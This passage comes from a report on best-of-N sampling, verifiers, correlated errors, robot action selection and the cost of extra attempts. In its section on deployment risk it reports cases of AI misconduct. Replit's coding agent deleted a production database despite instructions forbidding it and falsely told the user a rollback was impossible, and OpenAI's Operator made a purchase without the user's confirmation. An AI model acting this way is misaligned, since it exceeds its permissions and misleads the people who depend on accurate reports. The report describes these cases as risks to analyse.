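Real models tend to resemble the stronger model in this example. Across the 128 MATH problems, the success rates of the Llama model and Gemma-7B had a correlation of 0.80, where 1 is a perfect linear relationship. On 38 of the problems, both models succeeded less than 5% of the time. If their strengths had been unrelated, mixing them should have added about 5 percentage points, but it added only 1.6. Iyengar's method, which estimates the correlation from a small set of marked answers, predicted a gain of 2.4 points.

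Software repair shows a similar pattern with far more systems. Of the 500 issues in SWE-bench Verified, 26 were solved by none of the 175 submitted systems, and 67 were each solved by fewer than 5% of them. The 26 unsolved issues may be very hard, but some may have unclear descriptions or faulty tests. Either way, another system of the same kind would probably fail on most of them too.

Ignoring these correlations leads to worse decisions as well as wrong forecasts. When Iyengar's method divided a sampling budget between models on MATH, its choices averaged 0.5 points below the best possible, compared with 1.7 points below for a version that assumed independent errors.

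### Differences that come from small samples

Models can also look more complementary than they are. Suppose five identical models each solve a problem 10% of the time, and an evaluator runs each one 16 times. Each model has a 49% chance of succeeding at least twice, but there is a 96% chance that at least one of the five does. On a set of such problems, each model would seem to handle a different half, and the evaluator might conclude that together they could handle nearly all the problems.

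In *Oracle Gaps in Reliability Coverage*, Cakiroglu, Dalkilic and Kurban (2026) developed a test for this illusion. They trained the same 7-billion-parameter model, which reads both images and text, five times on the same geometry problems, changing only the random seed. Each resulting model then answered each of 240 new problems 16 times. They counted a problem as handled if a model's measured success rate on it was at least 10%. Choosing the best model for each problem after seeing the results raised the share of problems handled by 11.3 percentage points over the best single model.

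They then pooled the 80 outcomes for each problem and randomly reassigned them to five imaginary models, 16 to each. This removed any real difference between the models, but the average gap was still 9.6 points. When they used eight of each model's answers to choose the best model for each problem and the other eight to score it, the gap fell to 2.0 points. Most of the apparent advantage was therefore due to sampling luck.

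The tests cannot rule out a small real advantage, because in simulations they detected a true gap of about 5 points only half the time. But the researchers also tried to exploit the differences by mixing the models, letting them vote, and training programs called routers to pick a model for each problem. None of these methods produced a detectable gain.

Longer training on two different datasets produced specialist models, each of which did best on its own kind of problem by a clearly larger margin than chance would produce. Even then, routers helped only when the researchers required a high success rate. The clearest gain was 3.8 points, at a required rate of 70%, and it was the only one of 36 comparisons whose margin of error lay wholly above zero. An operator with a reliable verifier can sample from both models without a router, but each model then gets only half of the attempts.

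### A mistake that almost every run repeats

Nearly all agents make the same mistake on *DMAIC-Bench* (Peng, Cheng and colleagues, 2026). Its 97 tasks ask an agent to analyse data from industrial quality control, where the result of one analysis determines whether the next makes sense. In 18 of the tasks, a chart shows that a manufacturing process is unstable. The agent should then look for the cause instead of calculating how well the process can meet its specifications, because that figure is meaningless for an unstable process.

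The researchers tested 13 recent models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5. Of their 234 first attempts at these 18 tasks, only 6 followed the correct route, and 216 calculated the meaningless figure. Eleven of the 13 agents did not solve any task on all three attempts. That alone would not prove a common cause, since rare successes seldom happen three times in a row even when attempts are independent. Models from six companies took the same wrong step in 92% of first attempts, which is much stronger evidence of a common cause. A majority vote would favor that wrong step. Even with a faultless check, an operator would need well over 100 attempts for a 95% chance of at least one correct run, assuming that every attempt had the same 2.6% chance of success.

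Lack of statistical skill does not fully explain the agents' errors. The benchmark pairs tasks that reach the same point with different data, so continuing is right in one and wrong in the other. Agents chose correctly 92% of the time when they should have continued and 19% of the time when they should have stopped or changed course. In 174 of the wrong choices, the agent had correctly reported the warning result before running the analysis that the result ruled out.

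This scoring is strict because it counts any forbidden calculation as an error, even if the agent's final report ignores the result. Experts who read a sample of the reports estimated that agents acted on invalid evidence in 47% of the cases where they should have stopped or changed course. That is still a high rate, given that the agents' own calculations often indicated the problem.

Changing the instruction affected the results more than repeating attempts could. When Peng and colleagues told the agents that a justified stop counted as finishing the task, GPT-6 Astra's accuracy rose from 23% to 79% on decisions to stop or change course, but fell from 82% to 67% on decisions to continue. Twelve of the 13 agents remained below 50% on decisions to stop or change course. An operator could run Astra under both instructions to get more varied attempts, but would need a verifier that can tell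 when stopping is right.

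## Whether an attempt can be checked before it takes effect

Best-of-N relies on the operator being able to discard failed attempts, but a payment to the wrong account does harm before anyone compares it with a better attempt. How much selection can help therefore depends on when an attempt starts to affect anything outside the system.

### Four kinds of use

| When an attempt takes effect | Deployed example | What selection can do | What it can't do |
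|---|---|---|---|
| When someone releases it | Patches from OpenAI's coding agent Codex | Compare finished attempts | Catch faults that the check misses |
| After a rehearsal in a copy | Replit's coding agent working on a development database | Compare results in the copy | Reveal differences between the copy and the real system |
| At once, but someone can undo it | Rolling back changes made by Replit's agent | Allow another try after a failure | Recover what the failure cost in the meantime |
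| At once, with no sure way back | Purchases by OpenAI's Operator, a web-browsing agent | Compare proposed actions beforehand | Take back the chosen action |

Proofs and designs for molecules belong in the first row with patches. Live speech, sent messages and vehicle manoeuvres belong in the last.

The same action can move from one row to another when the operator changes the system around it. Rabanser and colleagues cite a case where Replit's agent deleted a live production database, although its instructions forbade this. The agent told the user that a rollback was impossible, but the rollback worked. Replit then began separating development databases from production ones, so that an agent's mistakes would first affect a copy.

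Rabanser and colleagues also mention that Operator once made a purchase without the user's confirmation, and that a New York City chatbot gave businesses illegal advice. A shop may refund a purchase if the buyer notices the charge. The city can correct the chatbot's advice, but a business owner may already have acted on it.

### The risk that each extra attempt adds

Suppose that each attempt has a 1% chance of doing damage, independently of the others. The probability that twenty attempts do damage at least once is:

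1 − 0.99^20 ≈ 18%

Picking the best result afterwards doesn't lower this figure, because any damage from the rejected attempts has already happened. To keep the total risk at 1%, each of the twenty attempts could have only a 0.05% chance of doing damage. An operator who repeats attempts in a live system therefore needs each one to be safer than a single attempt would need to be.

Running the attempts one at a time and stopping at the first success reduces the risk. Let s be the chance that an attempt succeeds and d the chance that it does damage, and assume that no attempt does both. With no limit on the number of attempts, the probability that damage comes before success is d / (s + d). The table shows the case where s = 20% and d = 1%.

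| Attempts allowed | At least one success | Damage if all of them run | Damage if the operator stops at the first success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 1% | 1% |
| 5 | 67% | 4.9% | 3.3% |
| 20 | 98.8% | 18% | 4.7% |
| 100 | almost 100% | 63% | 4.8% |

Stopping at the first success gives the same chance of success as running all twenty attempts, with about a quarter of the risk. But the operator must be able to check immediately whether each attempt succeeded, and a failed attempt must leave the system unchanged. Many failed attempts on Thinkingbox left unwanted changes in the database, so in a live system a second attempt would have started from the wrong records.

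### Rehearsing in a copy

Testing in a copy of the system removes this risk if the copy is isolated and behaves like the original. The agent can then try a task twenty times, each in a separate copy, and the operator carries out only the best attempt on the real system. But if a copy is still connected to a live payment service, each attempt may move real money.

A copy that behaves differently from the real system works like a verifier that accepts wrong answers. Suppose 10% of the candidate actions succeed both in the copy and in reality, and another 2% succeed only in the copy. One in six of the actions that pass the rehearsal will fail in reality, however many the operator rehearses. The failure rate is higher if the operator picks the actions with the highest scores and those are the ones that exploit the copy's flaws.

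Copies of software usually leave out other people, so a rehearsal may find a free seat on a flight that another customer buys a minute later, and rehearsing an email can't reveal how its recipient will react. Physical tasks are even harder to copy. Wan, Yue and colleagues (2026) surveyed about 150 ways of checking robots in *No Free Checker*, including tests inside a "world model", which generates video of what would happen if the robot acted. They call the essential property outcome preservation, meaning that the generated attempt succeeds or fails as the real one would. Without it, a robot can perform better in the simulation than in reality.

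Judging such a video means deciding whether the robot completed the task and whether the video is faithful to reality. In one system the survey covers, VeoEval, a person scores every generated attempt. In another, GigaWorld-1, people rate a sample for both success and realism, and a model trained on those ratings then scores far more videos than people could watch. This reduces the human work of checking, but the model's ratings can also be wrong.

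### Trying a change and reversing it

When no copy is good enough for testing, an operator may be able to make a change for real and reverse it if it fails. *Co-Evolving Robot Orchestrators and Policies through Deployment* (2026) describes Robo-COP, a system that during use trains an updated version of a robot's policy, the model that chooses its movements. It checks whether the updated policy is better and restores the earlier one if it isn't.

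The researchers tested Robo-COP on three physical tasks in which a robot had to place several objects within a time limit. Each task had 50 trials for learning and 20 for the final test. On one task, the system adopted an update, and success in the final trials rose from 35% to 70%. On another, it rejected the update, and success stayed at 40%. The rejected update did little harm, since the robot succeeded in 44% of the learning trials, compared with 46% for a robot whose policy never changed.

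Average success across the three tasks rose from 38.3% to 50.0%. All the gain came from the one adopted update, and 20 tests are too few to measure it precisely. The method suits software well because restoring a policy brings back exactly the earlier version, but it can't repair anything the robot breaks during the trial.

### Parallel attempts in coding agents and reasoning modes

Coding agents are well suited to parallel attempts because a patch changes nothing until someone adds it to the software. In June 2025, OpenAI introduced an option in Codex that generates several responses to the same task for the user to compare. The user then acts as the verifier and has to read several patches instead of one.

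In its May 2025 announcement of Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, Anthropic described an automatic way to choose among several attempts at each software repair task in SWE-bench Verified. It discarded patches that broke the project's existing tests, then used an internal scoring model to pick one of the rest.

| Model | One attempt | Selected from several attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 72.5% | 79.4% |
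| Claude Sonnet 4 | 72.7% | 80.2% |

The gains of about seven percentage points are substantial. But Anthropic didn't report the number of attempts or the share of tasks with at least one correct attempt, so readers can't tell how many good patches the scoring model missed.

In February 2025, Anthropic reported that Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 78.2% on GPQA Diamond with one answer and 84.8% when a scoring model chose among 256 answers. This was a research result, and customers could not use the method in the model released at the time.

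Google released a reasoning mode called Deep Think to subscribers in August 2025. Google says the mode generates many ideas at once and can revise or combine them before it answers. The answer may therefore differ from every candidate, which makes the mode broader than best-of-N. In the announcement, Google did not say how many ideas the mode generates or how it chooses among them.

All these products pick an output before the user acts on it. Parallel attempts would be much riskier if an agent had permission to install its own patches on a live server.

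### Choosing a robot's next action

A robot handling a cup can consider ten movements and carry out only one. It has to choose beforehand because it can't undo a drop. The rejected movements have no side effects, because they exist only as numbers in the computer. But the verifier has to predict what a movement will do, whereas someone checking a software patch can run it.

Wan and colleagues explain that robots often need such early checks because a single wrong action can ruin the task or damage the hardware. Across the methods they survey, they also find that early, frequent checks that need few resources tend to provide less evidence about whether the robot will complete the task.

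Much of the recent work uses vision-language-action models, which take camera images and a written instruction and produce movements. In 2025, Kwok, Agia and colleagues (2025), in *RoboMonkey*, added selection to one such model, OpenVLA. Their system works as follows:

1. OpenVLA proposes a small number of movements.
2. The system takes a majority vote on whether the gripper should be open or closed.
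3. It fits a bell curve to the proposed changes in position and rotation, and draws further candidates from it.
4. A verifier with 7 billion parameters scores the candidates, and the robot carries out the one with the highest score.

To train the verifier, the researchers generated 20 million comparisons between pairs of movements. In each pair, they labelled the movement closer to a human demonstrator's as better. This method needs no human judges, but it can penalise a good movement that differs from the demonstrator's.

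RoboMonkey succeeded in 60% of 40 trials on a real robot arm with unfamiliar objects and instructions, compared with 35% for OpenVLA alone. Adding an older verifier, V-GPS, to OpenVLA lowered success to 30%, so a poor check can be worse than none. On ten simulated tasks, RoboMonkey raised average success from 49.8% to 56.5%. But success didn't change on two tasks that involved placing coffee pots on a stove, where OpenVLA alone succeeded 58% and 26% of the time.

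### Misunderstood instructions

A robot may also move precisely towards the wrong object. Kwok, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Verification Can Be More Effective than Scaling Policy Learning*, give the example of a robot that should put a plastic container in a drawer but puts it in an oven, where it could melt or catch fire. Before the robot starts, their system, CoVer-VLA, rewords the instruction in several ways. It then generates movements for each wording. The verifier chooses the wording whose movements best fit the original instruction on average, and then the best of those movements.

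With eight wordings of each instruction and five movements for each wording, CoVer-VLA raised success by 30 percentage points on one real task and 60 on another. The researchers deliberately chose instructions that confuse robots, so the gain might be smaller with ordinary requests. On three harder simulated tasks, average success rose from 3.8% to 13.1%. Success on one of these, stacking blocks, rose only from 0% to 0.7%, although the robot got further through the task. Better selection helped little there because the model could rarely finish the task.

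### Learning which choices matter

In *Learning Low-Latency Action Verification for Frozen Vision-Language-Action Models*, Hsieh, Zheng and colleagues (2026) used a much smaller verifier, called HDH, to choose between just two candidate movements. They let the robot attempt each task many times, recorded whether each attempt succeeded, and trained the verifier to predict success from the camera images, the recent movements and the proposed movement. The robot therefore makes some of its mistakes during supervised practice, which helps it avoid them later. However, each new task needs its own practice attempts and verifier.

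They ran 50 trials per task with and without HDH on a real robot arm.

| Task | One candidate | Better of two |
|---|---|---|
| Put a soft toy on a plate | 64% | 94% |
| Take a cube out of a drawer and close it | 38% | 52% |
| Put a strawberry in a closet and close the door | 32% | 56% |
| Average | 44.7% | 67.3% |

The gain on the drawer task could easily be due to chance. The clearest improvement was with the soft toy, where the robot without HDH sometimes closed its gripper before reaching the toy. In simulation, HDH raised average success only from 78.8% to 82.3%. Picking one of the two candidates at random gave 77.5%, so the improvement came from choosing the better candidate more often, not just from generating a second one.

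The robot chooses again every eight movements, which may explain how two candidates can produce a gain as large as 22.6 points. At 15 movements per second, a 40-second attempt can contain 75 choices. Slightly better choices can add up, just as small error rates compound over a long task.

Only a few of a robot's choices between candidate movements may matter. Park, Kim and colleagues (2026) observed in *DiVeR* that the candidates are nearly identical while the robot's arm travels through empty space, but differ much more just before it grasps or places something. They measured this disagreement inside the robot's model and gave moments of high disagreement more weight when training the verifier. Selection with this verifier raised the success rate by up to 13.6 percentage points over a single candidate and by up to 3.4 over the strongest competing method. Disagreement is an imperfect measure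 of importance, though, because it is also low when every candidate contains the same mistake, and selection can't help in that case.

### How much delay the task allows

A selection method that works in a simulator may be too slow for a moving robot, because a simulator can be paused while the verifier runs. The published timings come from different computers and models, so they are only roughly comparable.

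| Method | Time per choice without selection | Time per choice with selection |
|---|---|---|
| RoboMonkey, 16 candidates | not comparable | about 650 ms |
| CoVer-VLA, 16 candidates | 56 ms | 453 ms |
| HDH, two candidates | 681 ms | 718 ms |
| GPT-6 Astra as the judge, two candidates | 681 ms | 7,403 ms |

The last two rows are median times from the experiments by Hsieh and colleagues, and they include the time the simulator needed. Eight movements at 15 per second last about half a second, so a robot that waited more than seven seconds for GPT-6 Astra would stand still most of the time. An object could roll away while the judge was still processing an old image. GPT-5 took almost 28 seconds. Neither model achieved a higher success rate than the small verifier, although GPT-5 had far fewer trials.

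In CoVer-VLA, the verifier's final step takes only 8 of the 453 milliseconds, and nearly all the added delay comes from generating more candidates. The experiments used 40 candidates per choice, which the measured times suggest would take about a second on the same hardware. RoboMonkey avoids part of this delay by drawing most of its candidates from the bell curve, which is faster than running OpenVLA again. Its developers still acknowledge that it may not suit tasks where the robot must correct its movements many times a second.

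Some of the work can happen in advance. CoVer-VLA prepares its alternative wordings before the robot moves, and the real robot using HDH requests its next movements shortly before it finishes the current ones. Neither method helps when something unexpected happens and the robot needs a new plan immediately.

### Choosing a path for a vehicle

Delay matters more in a car, so any check has to be very fast. At 50 kilometres per hour, a car travels about half a metre in the 37 milliseconds that HDH added, 5.5 metres in the 397 milliseconds that CoVer-VLA added, and over 90 metres in the time that GPT-6 Astra added. These robot systems weren't built for driving.

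One solution is to prepare the candidates in advance. NVIDIA's Hydra-MDP, which won a driving competition in 2024, starts with a fixed set of up to 8,192 possible paths. It predicts whether the car would hit something or leave the road on each path, how far it would get and how comfortable the ride would be, then picks the path with the best combined score. In the competition's simulation, other road users followed their recorded routes whatever the car did, so the competition score doesn't measure how well the system would choose when another driver reacts to the car.

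Formal methods can also reject dangerous paths. Wan and colleagues describe reachability checks, which calculate every position a robot could reach while following a path and reject the path if any of those positions overlaps an obstacle. If its assumptions hold, such a check gives a much stronger guarantee than a learned score, but the guarantee fails if the sensors miss a pedestrian or the road is more slippery than the calculation assumes. The check may also reject every candidate, so the vehicle always needs a safe fallback action.

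### When there is no second attempt

In Iyengar's software repair runs, filtering a single patch lowered the share of tasks solved from 32.5% to 25.1%, because there was no second attempt to submit when the filter rejected a correct patch. Filtering can still be worthwhile if wrong patches do enough harm. Per 100 tasks, the filter rejected 7.4 correct patches and could have stopped at most all 67.5 wrong ones. Even if it stopped all of them, it would be worth using only if a wrong patch did at least about a ninth as much harm as a correct one did good. A programmer who reviews every patch anyway might prefer to see them all, while a company that installs patches automatically would probably want the filter.

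How strict the filter should be also depends on the task. Iyengar found that the judge was more lenient on easier problems. Averaged over runs with one to 16 attempts, a method that adjusted for this came within 0.33 percentage points of the best possible threshold, while a fixed threshold fell 2.62 points short and using no filter fell 3.58 points short.

### Leaving the decision to a person

An operator can set a maximum error rate and have the system pass a task to a person whenever its confidence is too low. *SIEVES* (Rodriguez and Rohrbach, 2026) points out that this is harder than choosing among candidates for one task, because the confidence scores have to be comparable across tasks.

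The test used questions about images. The answering model zoomed in on parts of an image and submitted those parts as evidence for its answer. A smaller model then estimated whether the answer was correct, whether the first model had looked in the right place, and whether the evidence supported the answer. If the combined score was too low, the system gave no answer. The table shows results for Gemini 3 Pro and the share of questions that a perfect confidence score would have let it answer.

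| Test set | Accuracy on all questions | Error limit | Share answered | Share with perfect confidence scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V* Bench | 94.3% | 5% | 95.0% | 99.3% |
| HR-Bench-8k | 90.1% | 1% | 14.4% | 91.0% |
| AdVQA | 81.4% | 10% | 33.3% | 90.4% |
| VizWiz | 43.6% | 20% | 8.1% | 54.5% |

On HR-Bench-8k, a set of questions about very detailed images, Gemini answered nine in ten questions correctly, but the system could release only one answer in seven within the 1% limit. A person would have to handle the rest, even though Gemini had answered almost nine in ten of those correctly. The smaller model couldn't identify the wrong answers well enough to release more of the right ones. With the looser limit on V* Bench, the system could release nearly every answer.

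A person can answer these questions later, but a moving robot may not be able to wait. Wan and colleagues distinguish systems in which a person decides when to take over from those in which the robot requests help. In HG-DAgger, a research system that its developers tested in simulated and real driving, the driver took over in unsafe situations. The driver's corrections became training examples, and the times when the driver took over helped set a threshold for recognising similar situations. This method requires someone to watch all the time.

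ThriftyDAgger reduces that burden by calling in the operator when a situation is unfamiliar or likely to end in failure, within a limit on how often it may do so. Sirius-Fleet is designed to predict failures across a group of robots, and calls for help less often as the robots improve. The operator can't prevent a failure if called too late, and saves little work if called too often.

The time available for a handover depends on what the system can safely do while it waits. A robot arm can often stop, and a customer service agent can tell a customer that a colleague will reply. A car on a motorway can't safely stop in its lane, so it has to keep driving until a person is ready to drive or it finds somewhere to pull over. Selection may help it choose a better path in the meantime, but every path it follows has to be safe the first time.

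## What the extra samples cost against one better output

An operator who can safely discard failed attempts still pays for them. The same money could buy one output from a more expensive model, or longer reasoning from the same model. Which option is cheapest depends on how often attempts succeed, how much it costs to check each one, and how much harm a wrong answer does.

### How many samples a target requires

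If a single attempt succeeds with probability p, attempts are independent and the verifier is faultless, the number of samples needed to reach a target success rate is:

N = ln(1 − target) / ln(1 − p)

A model that succeeds 70% of the time needs six samples to have a 99.9% chance of at least one success, and a model that succeeds 10% of the time needs 66. If checking a sample costs as much as generating it, six samples and their checks cost 12 times as much as one sample. A model that reached 99.9% in a single run would therefore be the better buy at up to 12 times the first model's price per sample, or up to 132 times the second's.

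Running attempts one at a time and stopping at the first success is much cheaper. On average it takes 1/p attempts, which is 1.4 for the first model and 10 for the second, though the user may wait longer. If a sample costs g and a check costs v, the average cost of a correct answer is (g + v)/p. The table compares a model that costs $1 per sample and succeeds 10% of the time with one that costs $8 per sample and succeeds 50% of the time.

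| Price of a check | Cost per correct answer, $1 model | Cost per correct answer, $8 model |
|---|---|---|
| Free | $10 | $16 |
| $0.75 | $17.50 | $17.50 |
| $5 | $60 | $26 |
| $100 | $1,010 | $216 |

The cheaper model costs less overall when checks are free, but when checks are expensive, the total cost depends almost entirely on the success rate. Even an operator with a perfect verifier therefore has a financial reason to want a more reliable single run, especially if the verifier is a person.

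### Many small samples or a few large ones

Iyengar compared several rules for spending a fixed budget of 4 to 256 units on each task. A sample from an 8-billion-parameter model used one unit, and a sample from the 70-billion-parameter Llama used about eight on MATH. His own method, SPLIT, starts with a trial on half of the tasks, for which the correct answers are known. It then calculates which models to sample, how many times, and how often to check. He scored every rule on the other half.

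The table shows how many percentage points each rule fell short of the best choice in hindsight, averaged over the budgets. For the first two columns, Iyengar simulated a verifier with chosen error rates.

| Rule | MATH, simulated verifier | CodeContests, simulated verifier | CodeContests, real tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| SPLIT | 0.54 | 0.82 | 0.62 |
| Always use the strongest model | 12.35 | 0.99 | 0.94 |
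| Divide the budget among all models | 16.73 | 3.62 | 2.33 |
| Use the model with the most accuracy per unit of cost | 19.81 | 5.31 | 3.74 |

The loss of 12 points on MATH comes from the smallest budgets, so it is a weaker argument for many small samples than it appears. A budget of four units is too small for even one sample from the large Llama, so the second rule submits nothing, while SPLIT draws three samples from the small Llama and solves 36% of the problems. At large budgets, always using the strongest model was close to the best choice. With real tests on CodeContests, its average difference from SPLIT was small enough to be due to chance.

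The last rule did worst, even though it resembles the formula (g + v)/p, which is correct for a single task with a known success rate. It probably fails here because a cheap model can have a good average on a mixed set by solving the easy problems, while the hard ones would take it thousands of attempts.

The best choice also depends on what the operator pays for. Iyengar priced each token in proportion to the number of parameters raised to an exponent, and varied the exponent to represent different kinds of cost. The table shows the results for CodeContests with real tests.

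| What the price imitates | Price per token, 70-billion model relative to 8-billion model | Loss from always using the strongest model |
|---|---|---|
| The same price for every model | 1 | None |
| Waiting time | About 3 | None |
| Commercial prices | About 4.6 | 0.9 points |
| Computation | 8.75 | 0.9 points |

A company that runs models on its own computers might therefore choose differently from one that pays a flat price per token. Iyengar calculated waiting time by adding up the delays of all the samples. This overstates the wait for an operator who can run the samples in parallel, because that operator waits only for the slowest one.

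Checking candidates uses the same budget as generating them. When each call to a model judge used as much of that budget as generating a candidate, always making nine calls per candidate scored 3.84 points below the best number of calls on GPQA, even though extra calls improved the judges' verdicts there. Always making one call scored 2.58 points below the best. On MATH-500, where extra calls did not help, making one call was almost the best choice.

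An operator can save some of this money by stopping work on a task as soon as the verifier accepts a candidate. In simulations based on the CodeContests data, stopping early gave about the same success rate at 5–25% lower cost. Spending the savings on unsolved tasks raised the success rate by 0.56 points on average.

### Longer reasoning or more attempts

An operator can also spend the extra computation on a single, longer attempt. Snell, Lee and colleagues studied this choice in *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally Can Be More Effective than Scaling Model Parameters* (2024). As Iyengar describes it, they used the estimated difficulty of each question to divide the computation between searching among candidates and revising an answer. Their work predates most of today's reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem at length before answering.

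McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), most of them at the UK's AI Security Institute, repeated the comparison with newer models in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*. They tested three generations each of Claude Opus and GPT-5, up to Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. They gave each task a fixed token budget and compared one long run with ten runs that each had a tenth of the budget. The table shows average success at the largest budget.

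| Benchmark | Budget in tokens | One long run | At least one of ten short runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 10 million | 50.1% | 78.4% |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 5 million | 41.7% | 60.6% |
| Terminal-Bench (command-line tasks) | 10 million | 65.7% | 72.0% |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software repair) | 30 million | 67.3% | 70.1% |
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 10 million | 62.5% | 65.3% |

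Ten short runs did better on every benchmark, but that advantage depends on someone being able to identify the successful run. The gains were largest on HealthBench and Humanity's Last Exam, where a language model graded the answers against rubrics or reference answers that an ordinary user wouldn't have. On Terminal-Bench and SWE-Bench Pro, where programs can test the result, the gains were only 6 and 3 points. The FrontierMath figures come from only 12 problems.

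On the three benchmarks that involve working with tools, splitting the tokens among several runs helped only when each run was fairly long. Extra runs don't help if they all run out of tokens before finishing the task. With a total of less than about 23 million tokens on SWE-Bench Pro, or 9 million on FrontierMath, one long run was better than ten short ones.

Newer models generally gained less from splitting one long run into several short ones. On FrontierMath, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6 all did worse with ten short runs than with one long run, and Opus 4.6 also did worse on Terminal-Bench. This trend is tentative because it comes from only six models, but it suggests that the case for many short attempts weakens as models get better at using a long one.

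Long reasoning also tends to beat majority voting, which needs no outside check. *The Sequential Edge* (Sharma and Chopra, 2025) compared the two at equal numbers of tokens, using five open models and three reasoning benchmarks. Attempts that built on earlier ones beat parallel voting in 95.6% of configurations. In *Reasoning Cache* (2026), a single answer of 256,000 tokens was significantly more accurate on olympiad problems than a vote among 16 answers of 16,000 tokens each. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) reports a similar result for tasks that require many steps in a row, where voting helped only marginally.

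*Does Thinking More always Help?* (2025) reached the opposite conclusion. With 16,000 tokens, parallel reasoning was about 22% more accurate than a single chain prolonged by telling the model to wait and think more. The results may differ because each team used the extra tokens differently. Sharma and Chopra had models build on previous attempts, and the *Reasoning Cache* researchers trained a model to keep improving over long stretches. Making a model continue after it has finished is a weaker test of what longer reasoning can do.

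For small programming tasks, the two approaches can cost about the same. *Fewer Bits, More Tries* (2026) compared one attempt with reasoning to eight attempts without it, using tests to choose among the eight.

| Benchmark | Accuracy | Time and energy |
|---|---|---|
| MBPP+ | Within 0.2 points of each other | Eight attempts used about 2.3 times less |
| HumanEval+ | One reasoning attempt 1.3 points higher | One reasoning attempt was 1.64 times faster and used less energy |
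| LiveCodeBench | Eight attempts 1.3 points higher | Similar |

An operator can also combine the approaches by telling the model that an attempt failed before it tries again. In *ReAPO* (2026), a small Qwen model attempted competition problems either independently or in pairs, where it saw the verifier's verdict on the first attempt before making the second. With only a few attempts, independent ones did slightly better. With more attempts, the pairs matched the success rate of 2,048 independent attempts using about 1.7 times fewer responses.

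### The price of a wrong answer

More attempts can make a system less valuable even if computation is free, because the verifier accepts some wrong answers. Stroebl and colleagues penalized these errors in *Inference Scaling fLaws* (2024), another version of their paper on resampling. They sampled 200 programs for each HumanEval problem and went through them in random order, submitting the first that passed the original tests. A correct program earned 1 point, a wrong one lost 0, 1, 2, 4 or 8 points, and submitting nothing scored 0. They repeated this with 1,000 random orders and calculated the average score for each limit on the number of attempts.

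When the penalty for a wrong program was four times the reward for a correct one, the best limit was five attempts or fewer for all four models, from the Llama 3.1 and Code Llama families. At high enough penalties, the best limit was zero. Stroebl and colleagues argue that a penalty well above the reward is realistic for some software, since a bug can create a security hole that attackers exploit.

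Outputs accepted on later attempts are more often wrong because most HumanEval problems were either easy or hard for these models, so mainly the hard ones were left after a few attempts.

The table shows the cost of errors in the earlier example, where half the tasks have a 39% solve rate and half have a 1% solve rate, and the verifier accepts 95% of correct answers and 5% of wrong ones. The figures are for 100 tasks, assuming the operator submits the first accepted answer.

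| Attempts allowed | Correct | Wrong | Score if an error costs 1 | Score if an error costs 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 19.0 | 4.0 | +15 | +3 |
| 2 | 30.5 | 7.2 | +23 | +2 |
| 5 | 44.7 | 14.5 | +30 | −13 |
| 20 | 51.9 | 33.3 | +19 | −81 |

Going from five attempts to 20 adds 7 correct answers but also 19 wrong ones. If an error loses 1 point, five attempts are best. If it loses 4, one attempt is best and five are worse than doing nothing. In general, when an error loses c times what a correct answer earns, submitting an accepted answer raises the expected score only if its probability of being correct is above c/(1 + c), which is 80% when c is 4.

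### How many proofs experts have to read

Human checking can easily cost more than the samples. *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini* (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, 2026) gives unusually complete figures. In December 2025, the team ran Aletheia, a mathematics agent from Google DeepMind, on 700 problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős that an online database listed as open. Aletheia, which includes a verifier that judges proofs in ordinary language, returned 212 responses as potentially correct. Mathematicians marked 12 of these as ambiguous and judged the other 200.

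| Standard | Responses that met it | Responses judged for each one |
|---|---|---|
| Technically correct | 63 | 3.2 |
| Correct and answers the intended problem | 13 | 15.4 |
| Also appears to be new | 5 | 40 |

Aletheia's verifier saved a great deal of reading by removing 488 problems, although nobody knows how many correct solutions it also removed. People could judge 200 of the responses it let through, and 137 of those were fundamentally flawed. Most of the first readers weren't specialists in the relevant fields. They quickly narrowed the responses down to 27, possibly making some mistakes, and left these to a smaller group of experts.

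The researchers spent the most time finding out whether a solution was already in the literature and whether it answered the question Erdős had meant to ask. A proof checker, which only checks the mathematics, wouldn't have helped with either task. Fifty of the technically correct responses solved a misreading of the problem, often a trivial one. The count of new solutions fell from nine to five as the literature searches continued.

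The First Proof project, which tests AI systems on unpublished research problems, needed even more formal review. Adamczewski and Bloom report in *FrontierMath Erdős* that 30 referees assessed 39 submissions in its second round, with two or three referees for each. Seven of the ten problems received at least one passing grade. The referees therefore wrote between 11 and 17 reports per problem solved, and the organisers would have to repeat the work for every new system.

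### Open problems at $300 per attempt

Adamczewski, of the research organisation Epoch AI, and Bloom, the mathematician who runs the database of Erdős problems, used Lean instead of referees to check the proofs. Bloom chose 68 conjectures that were open in August 2026 and that he considered especially interesting and difficult. Each of five models had one attempt at each conjecture, with limits of $300 and 72 hours. GPT-6 Astra settled two, for $218 and $247. The other four models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5.1, settled none.

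At that rate, each solution costs about $10,000, nearly all of it spent on failures. The actual run cost more. OpenAI had not yet published Astra's prices, so the researchers calculated its spending using GPT-5.6 Sol's prices, which were about half as high. Attempts that used up the budget actually cost $545–572 each, and all the attempts together, including the successful ones, cost roughly $37,000. The run also produced a third solution, which the researchers didn't count because it had cost $405.

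They then made further attempts with Astra, many with larger budgets or a different agent setup. These attempts were less systematic, so the results are not a benchmark score.

| Problem | Successful attempts | Cost of each success |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 74 | 6 of 6 | $47–271 |
| 126 | 4 of 4 | $154–249 |
| 548 | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | 1 of 3 | $617 |

All attempts together cost over $220,000, or more than $44,000 for each of the five problems solved. The 14 successful attempts account for about $4,600 of this. Astra made another 172 attempts at 56 problems it never solved, trying each two to five times.

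Astra solved problems 74 and 126 on every attempt, so repetition was unnecessary there. Repetition may have helped on the other three problems, but every success on those cost more than $300, so longer attempts may have mattered more than additional ones. The two effects can't be separated using these runs. A few failures also don't show that Astra can't solve a problem. After three failures in a row, the success rate could still be as high as 63%, at 95% confidence.

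Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that 17 of the 68 problems had been solved by 29 October 2026, many of them in OpenAI's October release. Another AI system could therefore solve some of the problems on which Astra had failed.

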